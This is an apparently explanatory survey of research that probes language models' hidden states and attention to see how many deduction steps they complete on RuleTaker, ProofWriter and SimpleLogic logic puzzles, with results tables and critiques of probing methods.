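# Probing hidden states for how many deduction steps a language model has completed

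## Proof depth, hidden states and probes

To study how a language model reasons, researchers give it a logic question, record the numbers it computes before answering, and train small predictors, called probes, to recover intermediate conclusions from those numbers. Suppose a prompt states that Bob is big, that big people are rough and that rough people are green. A model that correctly answers "true" to "Bob is green" may have first worked out that Bob is rough, or it may have relied on a pattern in the wording of such puzzles, and researchers can't tell which from the answer alone.

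The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes implicit reasoning, which happens wholly inside the network, from explicit reasoning, which the model writes out as a chain of thought before it answers. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps and calculates upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. These bounds limit what a model could work out without writing it down, but finding out what it does work out requires examining its hidden states.

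### Facts, rules and proof depth

Many of the puzzles come from two related datasets. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker to test whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, could learn to apply rules written in English. Each example pairs a theory with a query. The theory is a list of facts, such as "Alan is blue", and if-then rules, such as "Big people are rough". The query is a statement that the model must judge true or false from the theory alone. A program generates the theories at random, with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules each, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) reused these puzzles, fixed some inconsistencies in how they handled negation, and attached every possible proof of every conclusion.

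*From Chains to DAGs* (Zhong, He and Mesgarani, 2026) uses as its worked example a ProofWriter theory with nine rules and fourteen facts about four people. The query is "Fiona is nice", but the only facts given about Fiona are that she is cold and that she is kind. Forward chaining can settle the query mechanically. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the new conclusions to the facts, and repeats until a round adds nothing.

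| Round | New statement about Fiona | Conditions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cold | none: the theory states it |
| 1 | green | cold |
| 2 | young | green |
| 3 | smart | green and young |
| 4 | red | smart |
| 5 | nice | green and red |

A sixth round yields nothing new, and the query is true. The round in which a statement first appears is its forward depth, and stated facts have forward depth 0. Proof depth is the number of successive rule applications needed to reach a conclusion. Since a conclusion can have several proofs, Clark and colleagues use the shallowest, which makes proof depth equal to forward depth in a theory without negation. The depth of a conclusion is 1 plus the depth of the deepest condition in the rule that produces it. If several rules produce it, its depth is the smallest of these values. "Nice" requires "green" (depth 1) and "red" (depth 4), so its depth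 is 1 + 4 = 5. Although an arrow runs directly from "green" to "nice", the proof takes more than two steps because the rule cannot fire until "red" has also been derived.

The same word can occur at different depths. In this theory "nice" first appears in round 1 for Erin, round 2 for Dave, round 3 for Gary and round 5 for Fiona, because the theory states more about some of them than about others. A probe could not distinguish these four cases from the word "nice" alone.

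The theory does not state "Dave is kind", and no rule has "kind" as its conclusion, so forward chaining never derives it. RuleTaker uses the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the theory cannot prove as false. Tafjord and colleagues also offer an open-world version of the dataset, where the right answer would be "unknown". The choice affects what depth means for a false query. "Fiona is not nice" is false because a proof of depth 5 contradicts it, whereas "Dave is kind" is false because there is no proof of it. RuleTaker still gives queries of the second kind a depth, based on the failed search for a proof. Tafjord and colleagues mark them as having no depth in most of their results, which seems safer for a probing study because there is no chain of deductions that the model could have partly completed.

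Zhong and colleagues define depth in another way. They draw the proof as a directed acyclic graph (the DAG of their title), in which arrows run from premises to conclusions and never loop back. They measure the longest path from each statement to the final conclusion, and subtract that from the longest such path in the graph. For Fiona this gives the same numbers, 0 to 5, but it can differ from forward depth. If the last rule also required Fiona to be kind, that given fact would be one step from the end and receive a depth of 4, although its forward depth is 0. A probe trained on such labels would partly learn how late in the proof a statement is used, which can differ from how many steps it took to derive.

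### Hidden states and the direct answer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token gets a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network revises that vector in turn. A token's vector after a given layer is a hidden state. A 200-token prompt in a 40-layer network therefore produces a 200-by-40 grid of hidden states, plus a starting row of token vectors that no layer has yet revised.

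Attention, the part of each layer that lets one position draw on the states of others, moves information between tokens. In a GPT-type model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If the prompt puts the theory before the query, the hidden states over the theory therefore cannot depend on the query. Any deduction there has to proceed without regard to which conclusion the query names, much as forward chaining does. Deduction aimed at "Fiona is nice" can begin only at the tokens of the query.

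After the last layer, an output step turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token is chosen from those scores. If the first token the model writes is "true" or "false", it has given a direct answer, computed in one pass through the layers. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a hidden state draws only on the layer below it, so in one pass information can travel at most as many steps as there are layers. A chain of thought loosens this limit because each written token goes back into the input and starts a new pass.

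Forty layers may not be ample room for five deductions, because the architecture reserves none of them for logic. The same layers also have to join word pieces into words, work out which sentences are rules, and match "someone" in a rule to Fiona.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the basic instrument for image classifiers and compared it to a thermometer, which one can place at many points without disturbing what it measures. Their probe computes

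softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are weights that the probe learns, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the target is a number, such as a depth, a single weighted sum of the entries of *h* will do.

To probe for statements such as "Fiona is smart", a researcher freezes the model's weights, runs the model on thousands of theories, stores the hidden states, and labels each statement using a logic solver. The researcher then trains a separate probe for each layer to predict the labels from that layer's states. Each probe has to be scored on theories it wasn't trained on, because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training data. A quantity is decodable at a layer if that layer's probe recovers it.

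An argument by Alain and Bengio explains why the probe is so simple. No layer can add information about the input; it can only put existing information into a more convenient form. The text of the theory already determines whether Fiona is nice, so a powerful enough probe with access to every token could work out the answer before the model had done any computation. Its success would measure the probe's ability to do logic rather than the model's. A weighted sum can do little logic by itself, so when it begins to succeed at some layer, either the model has put the information into a plainer form there or attention has carried it to a token that previously lacked it.

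Even so, a good probe score needs careful interpretation. Alain and Bengio found that the random, untrained layers of a small digit-recognition network cut their probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a probe can score better because of processing that the network never learned. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), points out that the score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as much as on the model, and that it doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. One way to check the probe itself is to train it on a control task, whose arbitrary labels it can learn only by memorising. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports probes that told deductive, inductive and abductive problems apart with perfect accuracy, but only because the problems differed in format. Giving every problem the same format avoids this.

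Researchers often use two other tools alongside probes. One is the logit lens, which needs no training. It passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's own output step and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If "red" topped the list halfway through the layers while the model was processing the Fiona query, that would hint that the model had reached the fourth deduction. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite such a token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

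Activation patching intervenes in the computation. One could run the model on the Fiona theory, then on a copy that replaces "Fiona is cold" with "Fiona is round", which breaks the proof. During the second run, one would overwrite one hidden state with its counterpart from the first. If the answer changes back to "true", that state was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that copying in the opposite direction tests whether the state was necessary, and that neither result implies the other.

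### Truth, depth and progress

Probing studies of deduction aim at three different quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most direct target for a probe is whether a particular conclusion holds, such as whether Fiona is smart. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reads from the hidden states, layer by layer, whether each statement in a problem is provable, and checks the readings against a logic solver.

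Other studies try to recover a statement's position in the proof. Zhong and colleagues feed the model a theory followed by one statement from its proof, average the hidden states over that statement's tokens, and train a probe to score deeper statements higher. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) looks for the statement's position in the model's attention weights.

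The quantity that gives the subject its interest is progress, meaning how many deduction steps the model has completed by a given layer. No solver can supply the label for this one. That "Fiona is red" has depth 4 is a fact about the theory, and it is the same at layer 3 as at layer 30. That the model has got as far as "red" by layer 20 would be a fact about the model, and researchers have to infer it from probes for truth or depth. (Progress in this sense also differs from progress through a written solution. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trains probes on the latter, with the position in the text as the label.)

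A probe that reads the final answer accurately at some layer does not establish that the model has completed the deduction there. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), which trains such a probe at every layer, takes high accuracy to indicate that "the reasoning is complete" at that layer. But the state may hold a good guess that the model reached by a shortcut, without deriving any intermediate conclusion. Shortcuts are common enough to be a concern. Pan and colleagues describe work by Yang and co-workers on multi-step factual questions in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three without them. High accuracy also does not show when the model computed the answer. Each layer adds its contribution to the state it receives and passes on the sum, so, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) observes, a layer may score well merely because it retains what a much earlier layer added. That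 paper looks instead for the layer at which the probe's score climbs most steeply. A steep climb is better evidence of when something happened than a high score is, though it still does not show that a deduction caused it. Nor does a low score prove that the conclusion is absent, because it may sit at a token nobody probed, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

Success at predicting depth labels is also hard to interpret. In the set-up of Zhong and colleagues, the input already contains the statement, so the model can represent "Fiona is red" without deriving it, and every statement the probe sees comes from a valid proof. If the probe places "red" after "smart", the hidden states carry something that correlates with order in the proof. The model may have retraced the derivation, or the hidden states may reflect that one statement repeats a sentence of the theory while another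 matches only the end of a rule, a difference that helps separate early statements from late ones. Zhong and colleagues say that their probes measure what information is accessible, not what the model uses.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis being tested is that conclusions of greater proof depth become decodable at later layers. For Fiona, "green" should become decodable first, then "young", "smart" and "red", and "nice" last. More generally, the earliest layer at which a probe recovers conclusions of forward depth *k* clearly better than a control does should rise with *k*.

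The hypothesis predicts the order in which steps are completed across layers, but the steps need not be evenly spaced or take one layer each. Each layer updates all positions at once, so a single layer might join two stretches of a chain that earlier layers had each completed. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) calculates that the number of reachable steps can grow exponentially with the layer count.

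A similar claim exists for questions that chain facts from memory, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Each link is a hop, and the director is the bridge between the two facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) uses the name "hop-aligned circuits hypothesis" for the claim that the model resolves the hops in order as it goes up the layers. It also reports cases where the entity from a later hop becomes readable before the bridge does, which is direct evidence against the hypothesis.

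Less dramatic results would count against the hypothesis too. Conclusions of depth 1 and depth 5 might become decodable at the same layer. The rise with depth might appear just as strongly when the model sees the statements without the theory, where there is nothing to deduce from. Or patching might show that the intermediate conclusions are idle: if swapping the state that carries "Fiona is red" for one that lacks it never changed the answer, then "red" was readable but there would be no evidence that the model built on it. (A backup copy elsewhere in the network could produce the same null result, so one failed patch would not settle the matter.)

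An accuracy threshold can also make the hypothesis look true when it is false. Suppose an experimenter calls a conclusion decodable once the probe passes 90% accuracy, and the curves for depth 1 and depth 5 both start to climb at layer 10 and level off at layer 20, the first at 99% and the second at 91%. The deeper conclusion crosses the threshold several layers later, although the model may have been computing both over the same layers. Inferring deduction steps from layers therefore requires comparing the shapes of the curves as well as the points where they cross a threshold.

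## RuleTaker and ProofWriter: answering at proof depths not seen in training

Before researchers looked for deduction steps inside networks, they had only indirect evidence of them. They trained a model on questions with short proofs and tested it on questions with longer ones. A model that had only stored patterns for proofs of up to three steps should fail at five, whereas a model that had learned to apply rules repeatedly might succeed. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are now old. They still matter because probing studies reuse their datasets, and a model can reach the right answers in those datasets in several ways without doing the deduction.

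### Training on short proofs, testing on long ones

Clark and colleagues built five sets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum proof depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 steps. For each theory, a program derived every consequence and picked provable statements at each depth. It left some unchanged ("Bob is green", true) and negated others ("Bob is not green", false). It then added an equal number of unprovable statements and negated half of them, so that "true" and "false" were equally common. No theory appeared in both training and test data.

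The model was RoBERTa-large, an encoder that classifies text rather than generating it. Every position in an encoder can attend to every other, so the hidden states over the theory can depend on the query, unlike in a GPT-type model. A classifier reads the answer from the final hidden state of a marker token at the start of the input, so every answer is a direct answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on a shared test set. Italics mark depths not seen in training.

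| Proof depth of question | Trained to depth 0 | To depth 1 | To depth 2 | To depth 3 | To depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | *57.9* | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | *34.3* | *36.8* | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | *20.4* | *23.1* | *71.1* | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | *10.2* | *11.4* | *43.4* | *98.8* | 99.2 |
| 5 | *11.2* | *12.3* | *37.2* | *97.6* | 99.8 |

A model trained to depth 3 loses little accuracy at depths 4 and 5, but one trained to depth 2 drops to 37.2% at depth 5, which is below chance. Clark and colleagues explain that the depth-0 model scores below chance because it learned to call everything false unless the theory states it, and most of the deep questions concern provable statements. If the depth-2 model similarly learned to call statements false unless they follow within two steps, that would explain its low score.

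This makes the depth-3 result more surprising than it looks. Training doesn't penalise a model that searches for three rounds and then assumes there is no proof, because no training question has a longer one. However, in the closed-world data that Tafjord and colleagues released, theories in the depth-3 set have consequences of depth up to 7, so only the questions were of a new depth.

The model may have learned to chain rules without a fixed limit, but it could also have relied on a shortcut that works because few deep queries are unprovable. RuleTaker bases the depth of an unprovable query on the failed search for a proof, and few such searches run deep. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that in the open-world version of ProofWriter, which labels depth in the same way, the share of queries whose answer is "unknown" falls from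 69% at depth 0 to 3% at depth 5. A model that assumes every depth-5 query can be settled will therefore rarely be wrong. Since any statement with a proof of depth 1 or more is the conclusion of some rule, a model could answer nearly all the deep questions correctly by checking whether a rule ends in the queried statement, without checking whether the rule's conditions hold.

RoBERTa can't be relying on that check alone, because the depth-3 model scores 98.9% on the full test set, where about half of the questions concern unprovable statements. But it might fall back on the check when a deduction gets long, and one of Clark and colleagues' tests gives weak evidence of this. They wrote rules about electrical circuits by hand and tested the trained models on them. On the most complex set, the model trained to depth 1 scored 97.5% and the one trained to depth 5 only 76.7%. Almost all the failures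 of the models trained to greater depths were on queries that matched the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were not met. Clark and colleagues think this happened because such queries were rare in the training data. The 2026 curriculum study avoids the problem by balancing the three answers at every depth, which fixes chance accuracy at 33.3%.

Clark and colleagues also tested whether the model's answer depends on the proof. They took provable statements, deleted one sentence of the theory at a time, and ran the model again. Deleting a sentence that every proof needs should change the answer from "true" to "false", and it did so 81% of the time. Deleting an irrelevant sentence left the answer unchanged in over 99% of cases. The model is clearly sensitive to the right sentences, but in about one case in five it still called a statement true when it could no longer be proved.

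Accuracy also depended on wording. When crowdworkers rephrased the theories in more natural English, the model trained to depth 5 scored 85.8% on questions of depth 0 and 25.4% at depth 4. Further training on rephrased theories raised depth-4 accuracy to 90.1%, so the model could learn the new wording, but its ability to chain rules did not transfer without that training. Clark and colleagues claim only that the model reproduces the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner, and they leave open whether it is "reasoning".

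### Asking for the proof as well

One way to learn more is to make the model produce its proof, as Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) did in *PROVER*. Their system, PRover, is built on RoBERTa. It averages the final hidden states over each sentence of the theory and passes the averages to two classifiers. One picks the facts and rules that belong to the proof, and the other decides which of them connect. This resembles probing, except that training adjusts the whole network to make the proof readable from the hidden states.

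PRover answered 99.3% of depth-5 questions correctly, but it produced an exactly correct proof for only 65.1% of them, compared with 98.4% at depth 0. The training data included depth 5, so this drop is not a failure to extrapolate. The measure is also strict, since one wrong connection makes the whole proof count as wrong, and on average PRover got six of the seven connections in a depth-5 proof right. Even so, about a third of the depth-5 questions received a right answer with a wrong proof. Either the answer did not depend on a complete proof, or the network had one that the two classifiers failed to extract.

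Tafjord and colleagues compared two ways of generating proofs with T5-11B, a text-generating transformer. In the all-at-once version, the model reads the theory and the query, then writes the answer followed by the entire proof. In the iterative version, it reads only the theory and writes one conclusion that follows from a single rule application. A program adds this conclusion to the theory and runs the model again, until the model produces no new conclusions. The program then looks for the query, or its negation, among the conclusions.

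Suppose the theory says that Charlie is blue and big, that blue people are kind, that kind people are young, and that big, young people are quiet. The iterative version might write "Charlie is kind" in its first pass, "Charlie is young" in its second and "Charlie is quiet" in its third. Each pass solves a depth-1 problem, although the last conclusion has depth 3 in the original theory.

Both versions trained on material up to depth 3. These are their scores, in percent, on the closed-world data:

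| Proof depth | Answer, all at once | Answer, iterative | Proof, all at once | Proof, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

The all-at-once version has trouble only with proof depths not seen in training. When trained to depth 5, it gets 89.3% of depth-5 proofs right, slightly more than the iterative version. The iterative version stays accurate on deeper proofs because its individual steps never get harder, and they are reliable enough that few errors build up over five of them. Its 98.9% score depends on a loop outside the network, so it does not measure how many deductions the network can complete in one pass. Chain of thought is a more general form of the same remedy.

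The all-at-once answers are more direct evidence on that, because the model gives them before it writes the proof. At depths not seen in training, the answers stay accurate much more often than the proofs do. The gap at depth 5 is even wider on the open-world data, where 93.7% of answers are right but only 35.1% of proofs. The model may have derived the answer and then failed to write out a proof longer than any it had seen, or it may have answered without a derivation and pieced the proof together afterwards. Tafjord and colleagues checked the proofs by giving the model each step as a separate question. On closed-world questions of depth 5, the model both gave a correct proof and confirmed its steps only 13.8% of the time, about half of the cases where the proof was correct. So even a correct proof is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

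These scores are also easier to interpret than RuleTaker's, because Tafjord and colleagues report unprovable queries separately. The all-at-once version got 99.6% of those right in the closed-world test. Its errors at depth 5 therefore look like those of the shallow RuleTaker models, which also tend to miss a proof when it is too long.

### Counting rules instead of applying them

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested whether such models deduce at all, using a simplified dataset called SimpleLogic. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and uses 5 to 30 attributes whose meanings are irrelevant to the task. Rules have one to three conditions and no negation, and proof depth ranges from 0 to 6.

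They first proved that the task fits inside BERT, an encoder similar to RoBERTa. A BERT with *n* layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs up to *n* − 2 steps. The proof is a set of weights chosen by hand. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with slots for three conditions and a conclusion, and each slot holds a tag for the attribute and a truth value. (If a rule has fewer conditions, the spare slots hold one that is always true.) In each later layer, attention lets every condition look up the conclusions that carry the same tag. The condition receives a value between 0.8 and 1 if some rule has already established it, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise. The layer then sets the truth value of the rule's conclusion to

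10 [ReLU(*s* − 2.3) − ReLU(*s* − 2.4)]

where *s* is the sum of the three condition values and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If all three conditions hold, *s* is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If one is missing, *s* is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Each layer thus carries out one round of forward chaining, and the twelve-layer version solves every problem up to depth 10. A probe on this network would find just what the layer-by-layer hypothesis predicts, with one more round of conclusions in each layer.

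Training did not find such weights. Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. The rules-first method draws facts, rules and a query at random and then works out the answer. The labels-first method decides at random which attributes are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with the decision. Both methods can produce any problem in the space, and the logic is the same in both. They trained BERT on each kind and tested it on both, with these accuracies in percent:

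| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of the two kinds restored high scores on both. But when the researchers adjusted the labels-first method so that conclusions had more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 dropped to 55.2%.

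Their explanation is that simple counts predict the answer. A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose Alice is kind, the only other attributes are young and green, and the query is "Alice is green". With one condition per rule there are six possible rules, such as "if kind, then young". The query is provable if the theory includes "if kind, then green", or both "if kind, then young" and "if young, then green". Counting the combinations gives the following:

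| Number of rules in the theory | Possible theories | Theories that prove "green" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

If all five sizes are equally common, answering "true" whenever there are three or more rules, without reading them, is right 79% of the time. The share of true statements rises with the number of rules because adding a rule can make a statement provable but can never undo a proof. Zhang and colleagues argue that the pattern therefore follows from the logic and will appear in any dataset unless its makers deliberately remove it.

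In their rules-first problems, the number of rules strongly predicts the answer. The answer is "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. It is also "true" for 90.8% of problems with 15 facts. That figure rises to 97.5% if the average number of attributes per rule is also between 2.65 and 2.75 (counting the conclusion as well as the conditions, and treating each fact as a rule with one attribute), and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules.

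To show that BERT uses such counts, the researchers built a version of the rules-first data in which the number of rules says almost nothing about the answer. The original model fell from 95.5% to 88.3% at depth 6 on this version. A model trained on the rebalanced data did better on labels-first problems of that depth, with 68.1% compared with 57.3%. So the count was doing some of the work, and removing it helped only partly. Removing several counts together quickly becomes impractical. For the combination of three just described, one would have to generate at least 56 times as much data and discard most of it.

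Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason, since the accuracy of a model that had would not depend on how the problems were sampled. The results at lower depths seem more mixed, because the rules-first model still gets 96.0% of labels-first problems right at depth 3. Accuracy could decline with depth in this way if the model completes a few real deduction steps and then guesses, or if it relies on statistics that happen to carry over on the easier problems. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

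The criticism also applies less directly to RuleTaker than to SimpleLogic. RuleTaker includes many questions about each theory, half with the answer "true" and half "false", so the number of rules in the theory is of little help in predicting the answer. A model could still use cues that link the query to the theory, such as whether any rule has the queried statement as its conclusion.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

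RuleTaker was close to solved in 2020 for models trained on the task, and newer scores on it add little. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) presents ReLIT, a transformer that passes its hidden states through the same block repeatedly before it answers, without any chain of thought. After training on 5,000 RuleTaker examples, it scored 97.6% across all proof depths combined, with an average of 5.2 loops per question. RoBERTa, trained on far more data, reached 99.2% on its own test set in 2020. ReLIT's average loop count doesn't show whether depth-5 questions took more loops than depth-1 questions, so it doesn't establish the paper's interpretation of the loops as thinking time that adapts to difficulty.

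*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on longer problems from a logic programming language, some with proof depths beyond 16. Accuracy falls with depth, more sharply when the query is provable, which the paper links to a conservative bias in the models. RuleTaker models trained on shallow proofs similarly treated conclusions they could not reach as unprovable.

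Other benchmarks vary the length of the proof or the puzzle. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models fill in missing parts of formal proofs. Most of the ten best models lose accuracy as the proofs get longer, but the best four lose very little and Gemini 3.1 almost none. Models also check finished proofs, and their scores held steady or declined more gently with length than they would if each step were checked correctly with a fixed, independent probability *p*. Under that assumption, a model would get a whole proof of *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*, which is only 36% for *p* = 0.95 and 20 steps. In *CogniLoad* (2025), models differ widely in how they handle longer logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1-0528 drops from 97% at length 20 to 56% at length 100 and 27% at length 250, while OpenAI's o3 scores 99% at length 20 and 94% at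 length 100. A longer puzzle may also contain more material to ignore, so puzzle length is not the same as proof depth.

Models such as GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 write out their reasoning before they answer. In the Prolog tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced up to 20,000 tokens per problem. A model could score high at depth 16 this way while completing only one or two deductions per forward pass, so these results cannot update the 2020 figures for direct answers.

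### Transfer between datasets, and the layers that hold the answer

If a model learned deduction from one dataset, that skill should help somewhat on another. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) trained 21 encoders on RuleTaker, SimpleLogic, the partly templated LogicNLI and the human-written FOLIO. Most of the models came close to solving RuleTaker and passed 90% on SimpleLogic. The researchers then froze the RoBERTa-large model trained on each dataset and trained a new probe on its final hidden state for each of the other datasets.

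Little of what the models learned on one dataset carried over to another. The model trained on SimpleLogic scored 51.0% on RuleTaker, where always giving the more common answer scores 50.0%. The model trained on RuleTaker scored 62.9% on SimpleLogic, hardly more than the 61.2% from a RoBERTa with no training in logic. That RoBERTa's above-chance score fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that simple counts predict the answer on SimpleLogic. The model trained on LogicNLI transferred best to RuleTaker, scoring 69.4%. The change of format may explain part of the failure, since SimpleLogic problems average 61 premises and RuleTaker problems 16. A model could chain rules competently in the format it knows and still produce nothing useful for a probe when the input looks so different.

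Pirozelli and colleagues also ran an early layer-by-layer study of logical deduction. In each of the four trained models, they probed the marker token after each of the 24 layers to predict the final answer. Through the lower and middle layers, the probes did about as well as they did on a RoBERTa not trained on logic. Accuracy then rose quickly in the last few layers. It also rose early only for SimpleLogic, which the researchers suspect comes from shallow cues such as the number of premises.

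They take the late rise as a sign that the models learned features of each dataset instead of general logic, because the upper layers of such networks tend to specialise in the task at hand. But real deduction could also produce this curve. The intermediate conclusions might form earlier at the tokens of the theory, with attention moving the result to the marker token, where the classifier needs it, only near the end. The probes would miss these earlier steps because they test for one label at one token and pool questions of every proof depth.

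Accuracy at unseen depths likewise doesn't show which steps a model takes internally. Suppose a model trained on proofs of up to three steps correctly answers that Fiona is nice, which takes five steps to prove. If the test has ruled out cues like those above, the model must be using a method that works beyond the depths it was trained on. It might derive "green", "young", "smart" and "red" in successive layers, as the hand-built BERT would, or it might join two halves of the chain in a single layer. Both methods would produce the same accuracy at every depth. To tell them apart, one has to look for "smart" and "red" in the model's internal computation.

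## LLaMA on ProofWriter: reading the proof from attention

*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023), by Hou, Li and colleagues, was an early attempt to find the proof inside a model. They gave ProofWriter questions to LLaMA 7B, Meta's 32-layer GPT-type model, and read its attention weights rather than its hidden states. They concluded that in many cases the model "indeed is going through a process of multi-step reasoning". Their experiments support a weaker claim, that the question's tokens draw on sentences in the proof differently than they draw on other sentences.

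### Two labels for each sentence

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one position draws on another. Each layer has many sets of these weights, called heads, so a 100-token prompt gives LLaMA millions of weights. Hou and colleagues reduced them to one number per layer for each sentence of the theory, which measures how strongly the question draws on that sentence. To calculate it, they kept only the weights from the question back to the theory, averaged them over the heads and over the tokens of each sentence, and took the largest value among the question's tokens.

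Their probe, MechanisticProbe, tries to predict from such a list whether the proof uses the sentence and, if so, at what height. For the query "Fiona is green", the proof uses the fact "Fiona is cold" at height 0 and the rule that cold people are green at height 1. For "Fiona is young", the next rule in the chain would have height 2. Only sentences already in the prompt get labels, so the probe never tests whether the model has derived a conclusion such as "Fiona is green".

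For both labels, the researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier. It stores the lists for sentences whose labels are known and gives a new sentence the most common label among the most similar ones. *MechanisticProbe* (2023), the code released with the paper, uses the eight nearest sentences and counts closer ones more heavily. The classifier has no weights to train, so it is less likely to learn the logic on its own.

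### Scoring against an untrained network

The raw result is an F1 score, which penalises both missed sentences and false alarms. Hou and colleagues calculated it for each label and averaged the results, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. They then ran the same classifier on the attention weights of a LLaMA with random weights and rescaled:

score = (*F*<sub>model</sub> − *F*<sub>random</sub>) / (1 − *F*<sub>random</sub>)

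A score of 0 means that the trained model's attention is no more informative than the untrained model's, and 1 means that the classifier makes no mistakes. For theories of four sentences, the F1 for finding useful sentences was 0.7924 with the trained model and 0.6238 with the random one. The score is therefore 0.1686 / 0.3762 = 0.448, or 44.8%. (The paper calls this baseline a control task, but it randomises the network, not the labels.)

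The released code handles the trained and random models differently. It gives the trained model four solved examples before each question and the random model none. It also drops some layers for the trained model only, and it averages over the question's tokens for the random model but takes the largest value for the trained one. These choices, rather than training, could explain part of the difference between the two F1 scores.

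### Results on ProofWriter

Without examples, LLaMA got about 50% of questions right, the rate expected from guessing. With four examples, it got 78.3% of depth-1 questions right, but with eight it got only 53.0%. Hou and colleagues therefore used four (the "4-shot" setting). They also fine-tuned LLaMA's attention weights on the task and probed that version, which answered every question correctly.

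The table gives percentage scores for depth-1 proofs. "Useful" is the score for finding the sentences the proof uses, and "height" is the score for placing them in the proof.

| Sentences in theory | Accuracy, 4-shot | Useful, 4-shot | Height, 4-shot | Useful, fine-tuned | Height, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.81 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 4 | 95.12 | 44.83 | 93.34 | 48.14 | 96.22 |
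| 8 | 92.19 | 27.39 | 83.75 | 40.09 | 96.44 |
| 12 | 90.53 | 26.23 | 77.58 | 32.70 | 93.45 |
| 16 | 89.55 | 17.18 | 77.85 | 21.07 | 89.31 |
| 20 | 88.38 | 11.10 | 79.99 | 15.84 | 94.11 |
| 24 | 86.13 | 9.39 | 80.32 | 17.33 | 94.42 |

All the accuracies here are above the 78.3% for depth-1 questions as a whole, so the probed questions seem to be easier than average.

The probe becomes almost unable to find the useful sentences as theories grow. With 24 sentences, its raw F1 is 53.25%, compared with 48.40% for the random network. A classifier that labels every sentence "not used" would score about 48% if two of the 24 sentences were useful.

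The model itself may still have found them. The fine-tuned version made no errors, yet its score fell in much the same way, from 48.14 to 17.33. Averaging over heads may explain the drop, since one head that picks out exactly the right sentence would have little effect on an average over 32. The information could also take a route that the probe ignores. The released code puts all the facts before the rules, so a rule's tokens can attend to the fact that satisfies it before the question begins. The question's tokens would then need to attend only to the rule.

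The height scores look much better, but the task is easier because the classifier receives only the useful sentences. With 24 sentences in the theory, it can order the parts of the proof only when those parts have already been identified, which falls far short of recovering the proof.

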